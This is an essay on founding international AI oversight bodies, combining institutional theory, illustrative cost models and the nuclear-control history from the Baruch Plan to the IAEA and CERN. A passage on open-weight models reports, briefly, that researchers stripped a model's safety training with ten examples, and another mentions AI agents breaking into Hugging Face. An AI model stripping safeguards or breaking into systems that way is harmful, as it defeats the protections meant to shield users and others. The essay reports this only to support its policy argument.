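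The United States does work with other governments on AI when it chooses the partners and the subject. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that in June the United States presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a meeting of Pax Silica, its supply-chain group, and called for partnerships among free-market economies. Its incident channel with China is another example. American policy has reversed before, over the Global Partnership in 2020. A government planning a new body can reasonably treat American refusal as likely for the next two years and uncertain after that.

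The American objections are therefore weak evidence that states can manage cross-border risks separately. But they make any body that needs access to American companies less likely to succeed, which matters at the later steps.

A task that needs several states may not need an organisation. In *Theories of international regimes*, Haggard and Simmons (1987) use "regime" for a multilateral agreement that regulates what states do in a given area. They point out that states can cooperate without one, as the leading industrial countries did when they adopted a package of economic measures at a summit in Bonn in 1978. Two home states could similarly agree to warn each other of AI incidents without founding anything, but they would need more than a promise if each had to know whether the other was telling the truth.

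### Does a suitable body already exist?

An existing body already has staff, a budget and members, which a government founding a new one would have to assemble. For AI, the choice depends heavily on what the body is meant to do. Three bodies already provide scientific assessment, so a fourth would need a special justification, but no existing arrangement can inspect a developer against its will or restrict development.

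When an existing body performs badly, a government has to decide whether to reform it or compete with it. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, studied coalitions of states and other organisations that used one international institution to challenge another. In their account, such a coalition first tries and fails to change a body from the inside. It then needs an outside option, another forum that it could use or create. If it has one, the existing body will normally adapt to avoid losing authority. Competition becomes possible when the body's leaders do not believe the coalition would use its outside option, or when a member or official with a veto blocks the change.

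The UN's al-Qaeda sanctions show how much credibility matters. The Security Council required states to freeze the assets of people it linked to al-Qaeda and gave those people little chance to appeal. In 2005 Denmark proposed an ombudsperson to receive appeals, but few people at the UN expected the Council to agree. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU regulation that carried out the sanctions, which put the whole sanctions system at risk. The Council created the ombudsperson a year later.

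The World Health Organization misjudged a similar threat. It had taken control of the Children's Vaccine Initiative, a project that five organisations set up in 1990, and let it flounder. In 1999 it announced it would close the project. Its critics set up a separate vaccine alliance, GAVI, in 2000 with significant support from the Gates Foundation. The WHO became a partner in the alliance but lost much of its authority over vaccines.

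A government can apply the same sequence to AI. If it wants joint inspections, it could first ask the network of institutes to conduct them. If a leading member refused, the government could propose that a smaller group of institutes begin without that member. The proposal would be credible only if the group had enough testers and at least one developer willing to admit them. Without those, the government has no outside option, and in Morse and Keohane's scheme the existing body continues unchanged.

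#### Formal organisations and looser arrangements

If no suitable body exists, the government also has to decide how formal the new arrangement should be. Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, identify centralisation and independence as the key properties of formal organisations. A centralised body has a permanent staff that works for all the members, and if the body is also independent, the staff can do that work without asking each member for permission. Verification needs both, because inspectors must apply one method everywhere and be able to report a finding that a powerful member dislikes.

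For other tasks, an informal body may be enough. Vabulas and Snidal (2014), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, argue that states use informal bodies in place of formal ones when they want more flexibility, speed or ambiguity, or weaker enforcement. An incident channel needs speed, and a group that compares testing methods needs to change them often, so neither has much use for a treaty at the start. Daugirdas and Linos (2023) write that powerful Western states turned to networks and coalitions of the willing because they had tired of losing votes to developing countries in international organisations and found the bureaucracies rigid and expensive. In the United States, both parties supported the change. A founder that wants American membership may therefore do better with an informal body, even where a formal one would suit the task.

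Haggard and Simmons observe that an agreement covering too many subjects is expensive and complicated to run, while a very narrow one leaves states little to trade with one another. Adding training or access to computing power to an inspection body would attract more members, but the body would need a larger budget and its staff would be less focused.

### What can this government supply that others cannot?

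A new body needs enough members to cover its cost. If, for example, a testing body costs 120 a year (in any currency) and is worth 15 a year to each member, the smallest viable coalition is 120 ÷ 15 = 8 members. With eight members sharing the cost equally, each pays 15 and receives 15, so nobody is better off. With twelve, each pays 10 and has a net gain of 5.

Founding a body is riskier if outsiders also benefit. Suppose the body publishes all its results and has nine members, each of which pays about 13.3 for something worth 15. A member that leaves still receives the full 15 and pays nothing. The remaining eight must then pay 15 each, so they only break even. If one more leaves, the other seven must each pay about 17.1, which is more than they receive, and they have good reason to close the body. A founder can guard against this by reserving some benefits for members, such as early test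 results, or by making contributions compulsory in the charter.

Members also differ in how much they gain. If one large state values the body at 60, only four ordinary members are needed to cover the rest of the cost, since 60 + (4 × 15) = 120. The smallest viable coalition then falls from eight to five. If the large state values the body at more than 120, it would gain even if it paid the whole cost itself.

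Scholars developed hegemonic stability theory in the 1970s to explain open trade. It holds that international cooperation depends on a dominant state, or hegemon, that gains enough from order to provide it when nobody else will. Applied to AI, the theory would imply that middle powers should wait for the United States or China to lead.

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separated the theory into a benevolent strand, in which the hegemon provides a benefit that others enjoy, and a coercive strand, in which it makes them contribute. The 1994 agreement on intellectual property, as Morse and Keohane describe it, illustrates coercion. The United States and other rich countries could not get stronger patent rules through the World Intellectual Property Organization, where each country had one vote, so they moved the issue into global trade negotiations. Washington threatened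 trade sanctions, and developing countries accepted a text much like the one the trade secretariat had drafted, because they would have lost the tariff cuts if they had refused. A government founding an AI oversight body could use access to advanced chips in a similar way.

Both strands depend on two assumptions that Snidal doubted: that the benefit is a public good, which nobody can be prevented from enjoying, and that states cannot organise collectively. If several states can provide the benefit together, the hegemon is not essential. Using simple formal models, Snidal showed that a hegemon's decline may even leave states better off as a group, with the gains distributed more fairly. He concluded that hegemonic stability is only a special case of cooperation.

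The criticism is persuasive for an AI body where the scarce input is money or expertise. Eight middle powers could pay for a testing laboratory or a scientific panel without American or Chinese help. It is less persuasive for verification, where the scarce input is access to companies, which only their home states can order. Adding other members can't make up for the lack of that access. To use invented figures again, if the home states' absence cut the body's value to each member from 15 to 3, the smallest viable coalition would rise from 8 to 40.

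A government should therefore ask what the body lacks and whether it is the government that can provide it. A home state can provide access. A middle power may have a respected testing institute, a neutral site for the headquarters, or diplomats whom both sides trust. A government that could contribute only money has a weaker case for founding the body, since many others could provide money too.

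#### Supporting an intermediary without controlling it

A government that has something useful to offer but should not lead can turn to orchestration. In *Two Logics of Indirect Governance*, Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2015) define this as enlisting an intermediary, on a voluntary basis, to pursue a shared goal. They contrast it with delegation, in which a principal grants authority to an agent and can take it back. For example, a ministry that hires a contractor to test models is delegating, whereas one that funds and publicly endorses an independent testing body with similar aims is orchestrating. It has to persuade that body because it cannot give it orders.

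The two methods usually fail for different reasons. A principal can choose the most capable agent, but the agent may neglect the work when nobody is watching. An orchestrator needs an intermediary that already shares its aims, and the one it finds may not be capable enough. Abbott and colleagues give the example of foreign donors who supported multi-ethnic groups in Kosovo after the war. The groups sincerely wanted reconciliation, but both sides despised them for staying neutral, and more money did little to help. An AI body might have a similar problem if its staff were committed to safety but lacked the skill to test the newest models.

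A government also cannot assume that an AI body it supports will keep the government's priorities once the body succeeds and has other donors. Something similar happened with European banks. After the EU created its single market in 1992, governments helped their national banks grow large enough to resist foreign takeovers. The banks then depended less on their home markets, and in the early 2010s many large ones lobbied to move banking supervision to the European level.

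Abbott and colleagues expect orchestration to be more common where the government lacks direct power, where many actors could veto a formal grant of authority, and where the task requires an independent third party. They mention that American presidents struggle to get treaties through the Senate, which would also affect any AI treaty. They also note that states accept the IAEA's on-site inspections only if they do not see the agency as some government's tool. Orchestration works badly when the intermediary would have to take serious risks for the government. A voluntary testing body that relies on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish a result that could end its access, so inspection eventually needs legal authority.

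If a middle power doesn't orchestrate a body, there may be no oversight at all, and even a fairly ineffective intermediary can be better than none. A body that only pretends to oversee developers is worse than none, because governments may relax their own checks if they believe it is doing the job.

### Will its leadership attract or repel the states that matter?

The states that matter are those the body cannot do its job without. A scientific panel may need only twenty countries with good researchers, and any twenty may do. A verification body needs at least one home state, and a limit on development probably needs both. A founder should list the necessary states before it counts likely members, because a long list of signatories can still leave out both home states.

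The Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States founded to intercept weapons shipments, shows what a powerful founder can and cannot achieve. Morse and Keohane trace it to an incident in 2002, when Spanish and American officials boarded a North Korean ship and found missiles and warheads, but had to release it two days later because they had no legal grounds to seize the cargo. Changing the law of the sea would have been slow, and the US Senate had never ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. So in May 2003 the United States announced an informal initiative with ten partners, and all eleven countries adopted its principles that September. By November 2012 it had more than 100 participants, including Russia.

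China, Brazil, India and South Africa stayed out of the Proliferation Security Initiative. China doubted its legitimacy, and in 2004 insisted on removing every reference to interdiction from a Security Council resolution on proliferation. The initiative could still work, because its members could search many ships without Chinese help. An AI standards body could also do useful work without these countries, but a body meant to verify limits on both American and Chinese developers could not, because China would control access to the Chinese developers it needed to inspect.

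Founders that are not superpowers can have more success with reluctant states. Germany believed that the International Energy Agency, which focused on fossil fuels, neglected renewable energy, so it led the creation of a separate agency with support from Denmark and Spain. The United States and the existing agency's secretariat both resisted. Seventy-five states signed at the founding conference in January 2009, and four years later well over 100 had signed, including the United States. The older agency also seems to have become more positive about renewables. Germany had the money and standing to start without American approval, and joining later required little of Washington. Those conditions would be easier to repeat for AI testing standards than for inspections, which would require American companies to admit inspectors from the start.

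Distrust of the founder may also lead other states to set up a rival body. Morse and Keohane's work suggests that this is most likely when the objecting states have their own resources and see no way to change the founder's plan. China and the United States both have such resources. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and no G7 country has joined China's WAICO. These examples give a home state reason to ask whether its name on the draft would do more harm than its money would do good, though neither proves that a different sponsor would have succeeded.

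A government can test some of this before it commits itself by privately showing the states it needs the same outline and asking whether they would join under its own leadership, under a middle power's or under joint sponsorship. If every state refuses every version, they probably object to the task itself, and changing the sponsor will not help. If the answers differ a good deal, the sponsor is the problem. The UN's scientific panel, for instance, won both Chinese and European votes with Costa Rica and Spain as brokers.

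However, Abbott and colleagues observe that a government can more easily claim credit for an agent it controls closely than for an independent intermediary. Ministers who want the publicity of a headquarters and a signing ceremony may therefore prefer to found a body even where quiet support would produce a stronger one. Conversely, a government that fears blame for a failure may avoid involvement in a body that needs a committed sponsor.

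The United States is competing for some of the same partners. The White House's summary of the New Delhi summit, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), ties the rejection of global governance to the pursuit of "real AI sovereignty". Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* noted that Kratsios had taken into account how many other countries want sovereign AI. A country that depends on American chips and financing may decline to join a new body even if it likes the charter, so a founder should ask what American support its prospective members could lose by joining.

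### Comparing the options in numbers

If the four questions leave more than one option open, a government can estimate the net value of each as p × V − C. Here p is the chance of success, V is the value of success to that government, and C is what the government would give up by trying, including money, staff time and diplomatic concessions. V and C must be in the same unit. The government first needs to define success, for example as a body that is working within five years and includes the states it needs.

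All the figures below are invented. They show how the method works and do not estimate the prospects of any real proposal.

| Government | Option | p | V | C | p × V − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home state | Found | 0.5 | 100 | 15 | 35 |
| Home state | Back | 0.3 | 70 | 4 | 17 |
| Middle power | Found | 0.2 | 100 | 12 | 8 |
| Middle power | Back | 0.35 | 80 | 4 | 24 |
| Either | Do neither | – | – | 0 | 0 |

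In this example, the home state does better by founding a body, and the middle power does better by backing another's. Each would value a body of its own design at 100. The home state has a good chance of building one because it can offer access to its companies. The middle power's chance is much lower because it has to persuade another government to provide that access. The middle power also values a body that somebody else leads almost as much as one of its own design.

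Suppose a rival body would halve the home state's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.25. The value of founding would then fall from 35 to 0.25 × 100 − 15 = 10. If r is the probability that a rival appears, the expected value of founding is 35(1 − r) + 10r, or 35 − 25r. Backing is worth 17, so founding is better than backing only if r is below 18 ÷ 25, or 72%. This assumes that backing another government's body would not provoke a rival. If a rival would reduce the home state's chance of success to zero, the threshold falls to 36%.

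Doing neither is worth zero only if the body would not be created without this government's help. Suppose other states would create it anyway with probability 0.2, and an outsider would gain 60 from its published work. Staying out is then worth 12 to the middle power, which is more than the 8 from founding but less than the 24 from backing. A failed attempt can also do damage, for example by convincing other governments that agreement is impossible. If failure left the founder worse off by a further 20, the value of founding would fall from 35 to 25 for the home state and from 8 to −8 for the middle power. A middle power in that position could still build up its own testing institute and offer the resulting standards to others.

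Cost is the easiest of the three inputs to estimate, because comparable bodies have budgets and foreign ministries know roughly what a negotiation takes. Errors in the cost estimate also matter less here. If the home state's cost of founding doubled to 30, founding would still be worth 20, which is more than backing.

The chance of success is much harder to estimate, because few earlier bodies resemble an AI verification agency and officials who want to found one are likely to be optimistic. The estimate also has a large effect on the answer, since if the home state's chance of success were 0.3 instead of 0.5, founding would be worth 15 and backing would be slightly better. The probability of a rival is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how other governments will read the founder's motives, and those governments have reason to exaggerate their willingness to walk away.

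The value of success, V, depends on how much harm the body would prevent, and experts disagree widely about how likely serious harm from AI is. If V is uncertain by the same factor for founding and backing, their order may not change, but whether either is worth doing can. At a tenth of the values in the table, every option except doing neither would lose money. A government can calculate each result with a low, a middle and a high estimate of V, and see whether its preferred option is best under all three. If the order changes, the government might back an existing body for a year or two while it asks the states it needs how they would respond.

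## Nuclear control from 1946: a leading power as founder

The United States twice tried to found an international agency for atomic energy. In 1946, when it alone had atomic bombs, it proposed an agency that would own the most dangerous parts of the nuclear industry everywhere. The Soviet Union refused, and the agency was never created. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a far more modest agency. It opened in 1957 as the IAEA, with the Soviet Union as one of its founders. A home state that wants to found an AI body today is in a similar position, because it has the technology but needs a rival's consent.

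### The American plans of 1946

In December 1945 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in Moscow that a UN commission should study the control of atomic energy. The State Department formed a committee under Dean Acheson, one of its senior officials, to prepare the American position. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal electricity authority, led the committee's technical advisers. They included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The Acheson–Lilienthal report appeared in March 1946.

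The advisers thought inspection alone would fail. Making fuel for a power station involves most of the same steps as making material for a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what each government intended. They proposed that a UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, should own every uranium mine and refinery and every plant with a military use. Countries could still carry out safer activities, such as research and running power stations, under licence from the agency. A government caught running a dangerous plant of its own would be breaking the rules whatever reason it gave. The Authority would spread its plants over several countries so that no single country would hold them all if the scheme collapsed. It would also do its own research, because inspectors needed to know as much as the people they inspected.

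The advisers behind this scheme believed that the Authority could "denature" fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb, but *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that this is not possible. The boundary between safe and dangerous activities was therefore weaker than the report assumed.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan at the UN, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and changed it. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, reports that Acheson's committee and its advisers declined to continue under Baruch, partly so they could criticise his policies. Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counterproposal five days later.

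| Issue | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | UN agency owns all mines, refineries and dangerous plants | UN agency owns or manages dangerous plants; private firms may mine and refine | No international ownership |
| Violations | No penalties listed | Punishment that no state can veto | Each state punishes offenders under its own laws; the veto stays |
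| American bombs | Given up at a late stage, with no date | Destroyed once the agency is working, with no date | Destroyed within three months |

The Acheson–Lilienthal report deliberately left out penalties because they might have suggested mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. Under the report's plan, the Authority would warn other countries if a government seized a plant. The report estimated that the government would then need about a year to build a threatening number of bombs, during which other countries could attack it with conventional weapons. Baruch thought the warning might be as short as three months. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that the Security Council's permanent members could not veto.

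The United States had insisted on the veto when states negotiated the UN Charter, because it did not want American troops sent to war without its consent. In 1948 a Senate committee said that all the great powers, including the United States, would still oppose giving up the veto over the use of force. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to accept a rule that his own country was unlikely to accept more generally.

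The veto also mattered less than Baruch thought. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace all pointed out that the only real punishment for a great power was war, which other states could begin without a vote in the Security Council. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a historian whom Wu cites, concluded that the issue gave the Soviet Union a reason, unrelated to nuclear control, to oppose the plan. Baruch could hardly compromise later, because he had told the American public so often that the veto issue was vital.

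#### The order of disarmament

The timing of disarmament was a more serious obstacle. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet Union kept a large army. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, argued that if the United States gave up its bombs in one step, the Soviet Union would be the stronger military power. The American plans therefore staged the release of information and the transfer of plants, and left the bombs until last.

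The plan's first stage was a survey of raw materials, which would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits while the United States kept its bombs and made more. Wallace complained to Truman that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the plan made it give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have left with the information after the survey and lost almost nothing.

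Gromyko's sequence had the opposite fault, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had agreed how to check that the Soviet Union was not building its own. The UN commission spent three years on the problem without settling it. According to Wu, the delegates at one point could not agree on what "destruction" of a bomb meant, since the nuclear fuel inside would remain dangerous after the mechanism was taken apart.

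### Why the Soviet Union refused

Joseph Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the American plan would have stopped it. Inspectors would also have entered a closed country, and a list of Soviet nuclear sites could have served as a list of targets. The fear of attack was reasonable, because American generals and several well-known commentators called for preventive war in those years.

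The Soviet Union also distrusted the proposed agency because the United States and its allies had a majority at the UN. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, predicted in 1946 that any such body would in reality be American.

Documents from Stalin's archive show that the Soviet position was more flexible in public than in private. In October 1946 Skobel'tsyn warned his superiors that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. The following month Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which published the documents, cautions that they do not prove Stalin thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. He also wanted to keep the United States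 from benefiting politically from its nuclear monopoly, and proposing a reasonable-sounding alternative helped him do that.

The Americans were not wholly sincere either. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. When the UN commission voted at the end of December, ten of its twelve members supported a report based largely on the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the plan needed Soviet consent, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked it.

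### Whether any plan could have passed

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. In their view, better diplomacy would probably not have helped, because the Soviet Union would have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States as a threat to its survival. They think agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power or a less ambitious Soviet foreign policy. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945.

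Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko put more weight on espionage. They argue that once the public learned Soviet spies had penetrated the American bomb project, it would have been "political suicide" for Truman to give up the atomic monopoly in return for a promise from Moscow. A Times Higher Education review of their book, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, calls the Baruch Plan "preordained to fail" for this reason. Another review, on the history site Not Even Past, places the missed opportunity before President Roosevelt's death in April 1945, more than a year before the United States made its offer.

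Wu is less certain that the plan was doomed and finds several American miscalculations. Officials expected the Soviet Union to take five to 25 years to build a bomb, so they believed they could insist on their own terms. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, three years after Baruch's speech. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War until September 1945, had wanted to bring the Soviet Union into atomic development soon after the war, before suspicion hardened. Wu does not claim that Stimson's approach would have worked and says it is hard to tell whether changing one or several factors would have altered the result.

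The evidence about Stalin supports the pessimists. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his bomb. But Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either, so we cannot infer from Stalin's refusal how he would have answered an offer to disarm at the same time. American politics made such an offer almost impossible. A better plan might have changed which side the world blamed, but it would probably not have produced an agency.

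### Atoms for Peace and the founding of the IAEA

By December 1953 Stalin was dead and both the United States and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. On 8 December, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly, Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other fissionable material to an international agency. The agency would distribute it for use in medicine, agriculture and electricity generation. Governments would not have to disarm or open their weapons plants to inspectors.

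The Soviet Union still objected at first. It wanted a promise not to use nuclear weapons, and in the spring of 1954 its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, warned that spreading reactors would also spread the material for bombs. The United States went ahead with Britain, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal. Most of these countries mined uranium or controlled territories that did, so the group could have started an agency without Soviet help. In July 1955 the Soviet Union said it would take part.

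By then the eight countries had a draft charter, which they renegotiated in Washington in early 1956 with four more governments: the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil. The twelve redesigned the agency's board to include seats for each region as well as for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. That autumn, 81 states discussed the text at a conference in New York. Homi Bhabha, who led the Indian delegation, argued that inspections would burden poor countries that needed help while the nuclear powers escaped them. He especially objected to letting the agency decide what happened to the plutonium a country's reactors produced. Under the compromise, a country could keep the plutonium it needed for peaceful work, subject to inspection, and would deposit any surplus with the agency. The conference approved the charter unanimously in October 1956, and it came into force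 on 29 July 1957.

Starting with friendly states gave the United States a draft and a credible threat to proceed alone. But the United States had also consulted Britain and Canada before approaching the Soviet Union in 1945, and one historian quoted by Wu thinks this looked to Moscow like a conspiracy. The order of negotiation therefore mattered less than how much the founder asked for. In 1946 the Soviet Union would have had to give up its bomb programme, whereas ten years later it could join the IAEA and sit on its board while keeping all its weapons.

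### What the United States offered and gave up

The United States promised the agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs use, and offered until 1960 to match what other members gave. The Soviet Union offered 50 kilograms and Britain 20. Congress had changed the law in 1954 so that American firms and officials could share reactor technology with other countries. The United States also paid about a third of the agency's regular budget in its early years.

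In return, the United States gave up much of its secrecy about civilian reactors and its control over the charter. It also dropped its 1946 aim of stopping its main rival from having the bomb. It did not put its own weapons under international control, and for years it accepted no general inspection of its civilian plants. The headquarters went to neutral Vienna, but an American congressman, Sterling Cole, became the first director general.

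The promised stock of uranium hardly mattered, because few countries asked the agency for fuel. The United States had signed dozens of bilateral deals that supplied fuel and reactors directly on generous terms, which left little demand for the main service of the agency it had founded. A home state could make the same mistake with AI if it promised computing power through an international body and then sold chips to the same countries on easier terms.

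Molotov's warning also proved partly right. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, using heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, but the IAEA did not inspect it. Governments that offer access to a technology in return for oversight need inspections in place before they supply it.

### How inspection powers grew

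The IAEA's charter gave inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", but only for projects that the agency supported or that a government asked it to inspect. Since most countries got their reactors elsewhere, inspectors had little to do. The board would report violations to the Security Council, where the veto still applied.

| Date | Years after founding | What inspectors could check | Main limit |
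|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 3½ | Small reactors, below 100 megawatts of heat | Only where a state had agreed |
| 1964–68 | 7–11 | Larger reactors, then reprocessing and fuel plants | Only the facilities or material covered by each agreement |
| 1970–71 | 13–14 | All nuclear material in states that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons | In routine work, mostly material the state had declared |
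| 1997 | 40 | More sites and records, often at a day's notice, and samples from the environment | Only in states that accept the Additional Protocol |

India and the Soviet Union opposed the rules of 1961. The Soviet Union changed its position around 1963, when it had begun to worry that other countries, especially West Germany, would get the bomb. The two superpowers could then work together, because inspection would apply mainly to other countries. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

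The treaty obliged member states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. Companies in West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would expose their trade secrets and that American competitors would escape the burden. In response, President Lyndon Johnson offered in December 1967 to open American civilian plants to the IAEA. The agreement to carry out his offer came into force in 1980, 23 years after the agency's founding. The standard inspection agreement of 1971 also limited routine visits to selected points where inspectors could measure the flow of material.

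Iraq showed how much inspections could miss. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council found that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at the same site. The International Atomic Energy Agency had mostly checked what Iraq declared. It spent the next six years preparing the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in May 1997. About 140 states now apply the protocol, but each had to accept it separately, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

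Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about the Baruch Plan and superintelligent AI, suggests that partial and targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than one powerful monopoly. The history of the IAEA supports that view, but the partial measures took four decades to become strong, and the agency's powers grew most only after a member had secretly come close to defeating the system.

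### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear inspectors measure how much uranium or plutonium enters a plant, how much leaves and how much remains, and they investigate any gap. Stealing eight kilograms of plutonium, which the IAEA counts as roughly the amount needed for one bomb, would leave such a gap. This kind of accounting would not reveal that somebody had copied an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because copying leaves the original in place.

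*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes how easily developers lose control of models once they publish the weights. Users can run smaller models on ordinary computers. Researchers have removed the safety training from a commercial model with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A charter that treated such models as permanently safe would make a mistake like the one about denatured fuel in 1946, because it would rely on a safeguard that users can undo.

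Belfield replies that inspectors should count computing hardware, because the largest training runs need enormous sites and specialised chips. He estimated in 2024 that the biggest run possible by 2030 would require tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. Many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, while each type of equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has six to 59 manufacturers.

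The sites are also concentrated in a few countries. According to figures Gomes cites from the research institute Epoch AI, the United States has about three quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI clusters, and China has about 15%. An agency that could inspect sites in both countries would cover roughly 90% of known capacity.

Counting chips also has gaps. Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had falsified shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, working under export restrictions, released a model that it said rivalled the leading systems at a fraction of their cost. Hardware inspection is therefore most useful for finding the largest training runs and much less useful for controlling models that already exist. Gomes thinks AI needs a body with a role like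 the IAEA's, combined with checks built into chips, software tests and legal liability.

Those technical checks might ease the conflict between openness and security that Zaidi and Dafoe identify in the events of 1946. In one method that Belfield describes, an inspector sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The inspector learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, so a state would reveal less than it would by letting foreigners walk through a laboratory. But the state would still have to disclose where its chips are, and a rival could use those locations to plan an attack, as the Soviet Union feared in 1946.

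#### Companies in place of state programmes

Zaidi and Dafoe note that governments ran the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies develop most frontier AI and will probably continue to, whatever governments do. This difference weakens the analogy with 1946 more than the analogy with the later IAEA, which inspects privately owned power stations in Japan and elsewhere. It can do so because the state has signed an agreement and requires the owners to let inspectors in. Belfield adds that inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty also work rigorously in an industry with many civilian uses. No state that is home to leading AI companies is willing to make them admit foreign inspectors. The United States did not require this of its nuclear plants until 1980, and by then the inspections posed little risk to its military lead.

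Additional nuclear weapons also become less useful to a country once it has enough to survive an attack and strike back, so it can then accept limits without much loss. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point like this for AI, where better models may keep bringing military and economic advantages. If Boudreaux and colleagues are right that the superpowers agreed on non-proliferation only once they were equally vulnerable, the United States and China may not be in that position on AI for a long time. They could still agree on limits that leave both programmes intact, such as keeping dangerous models away from criminals.

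#### Agreement on the danger

By 1946, people had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Risks from AI are harder to demonstrate. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 alarmed many governments, but nothing has yet shown the dangers of AI as clearly as the destruction of those cities showed the dangers of the bomb.

However, visible danger did not bring agreement in 1946. Stalin does not seem to have feared the bomb's destructive power much, and many American officials worried more about losing their lead than about an arms race. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that agreement on AI may be easier in some ways. The great powers now know more about each other, and their interests conflict less completely than American and Soviet interests did. They warn against drawing too much from the outcome of a single case and recommend studying how officials formed their beliefs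 and made decisions.

The speed of change in AI is a harder problem. The IAEA needed three and a half years to agree on even its first, limited inspection rules. GPT-4 came out in 2023, four years after GPT-2, and by Belfield's figures its training used 10,000 times as much computing power. An AI agency that started with weak powers could follow the IAEA's path only if its board could tighten technical rules without asking every member to ratify them again. The IAEA's board could do this in 1961 for projects already under inspection, but it had to persuade governments one at a time to accept the Additional Protocol.

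## CERN, the climate panel and the money-laundering task force: bodies that governments encouraged

The United States has also promoted international bodies that it did not try to own. In 1950, four years after the Baruch Plan, an American delegate to a UN agency proposed the kind of joint laboratory that became CERN, the European centre for particle physics near Geneva. European governments founded and paid for it. In 1987 American officials pressed two other UN agencies to create what became the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research. Two years later the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose rules against money laundering now apply almost everywhere.

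### CERN: an American resolution for a European laboratory

European physicists thought of a joint laboratory before the Americans did. In 1949 Edoardo Amaldi's research group in Rome studied what kind of accelerator it would need and what that would cost, according to a letter in Physics Today's *Cern’s Early History Revisted*. That December the French physicist Louis de Broglie made the first official proposal at a conference in Lausanne, according to CERN's timeline. But governments had not yet agreed to support the laboratory, and nobody knew how the United States would react. Physicists did not yet separate particle physics from nuclear research, which meant bombs and power stations, and the US government restricted what its scientists could share even with allies.

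Isidor Rabi, a Nobel laureate at Columbia University, removed much of that doubt in June 1950. With the State Department's authorisation, he proposed a resolution at a UNESCO conference in Florence asking the UN agency to help countries set up regional research centres. In Physics Today (2004), the historian John Krige argues that European physicists valued the resolution highly because they took it as a sign that the United States would not obstruct them.

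Rabi offered no American money. The New York Times' *An Atomic Center in Europe Is Urged* (1950) reported that UNESCO would help start the project and the participating states would finance and run it. After the conference, Rabi visited the Paris office of the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Europe, to ask whether it could pay for the early work, but it did not. The first contributions were tiny. By April 1951, UNESCO had accepted 2 million lire (about $3,125) from Italy, and France was considering a gift of about $5,555, according to Physics Today's *European Physics Laboratory* (1951).

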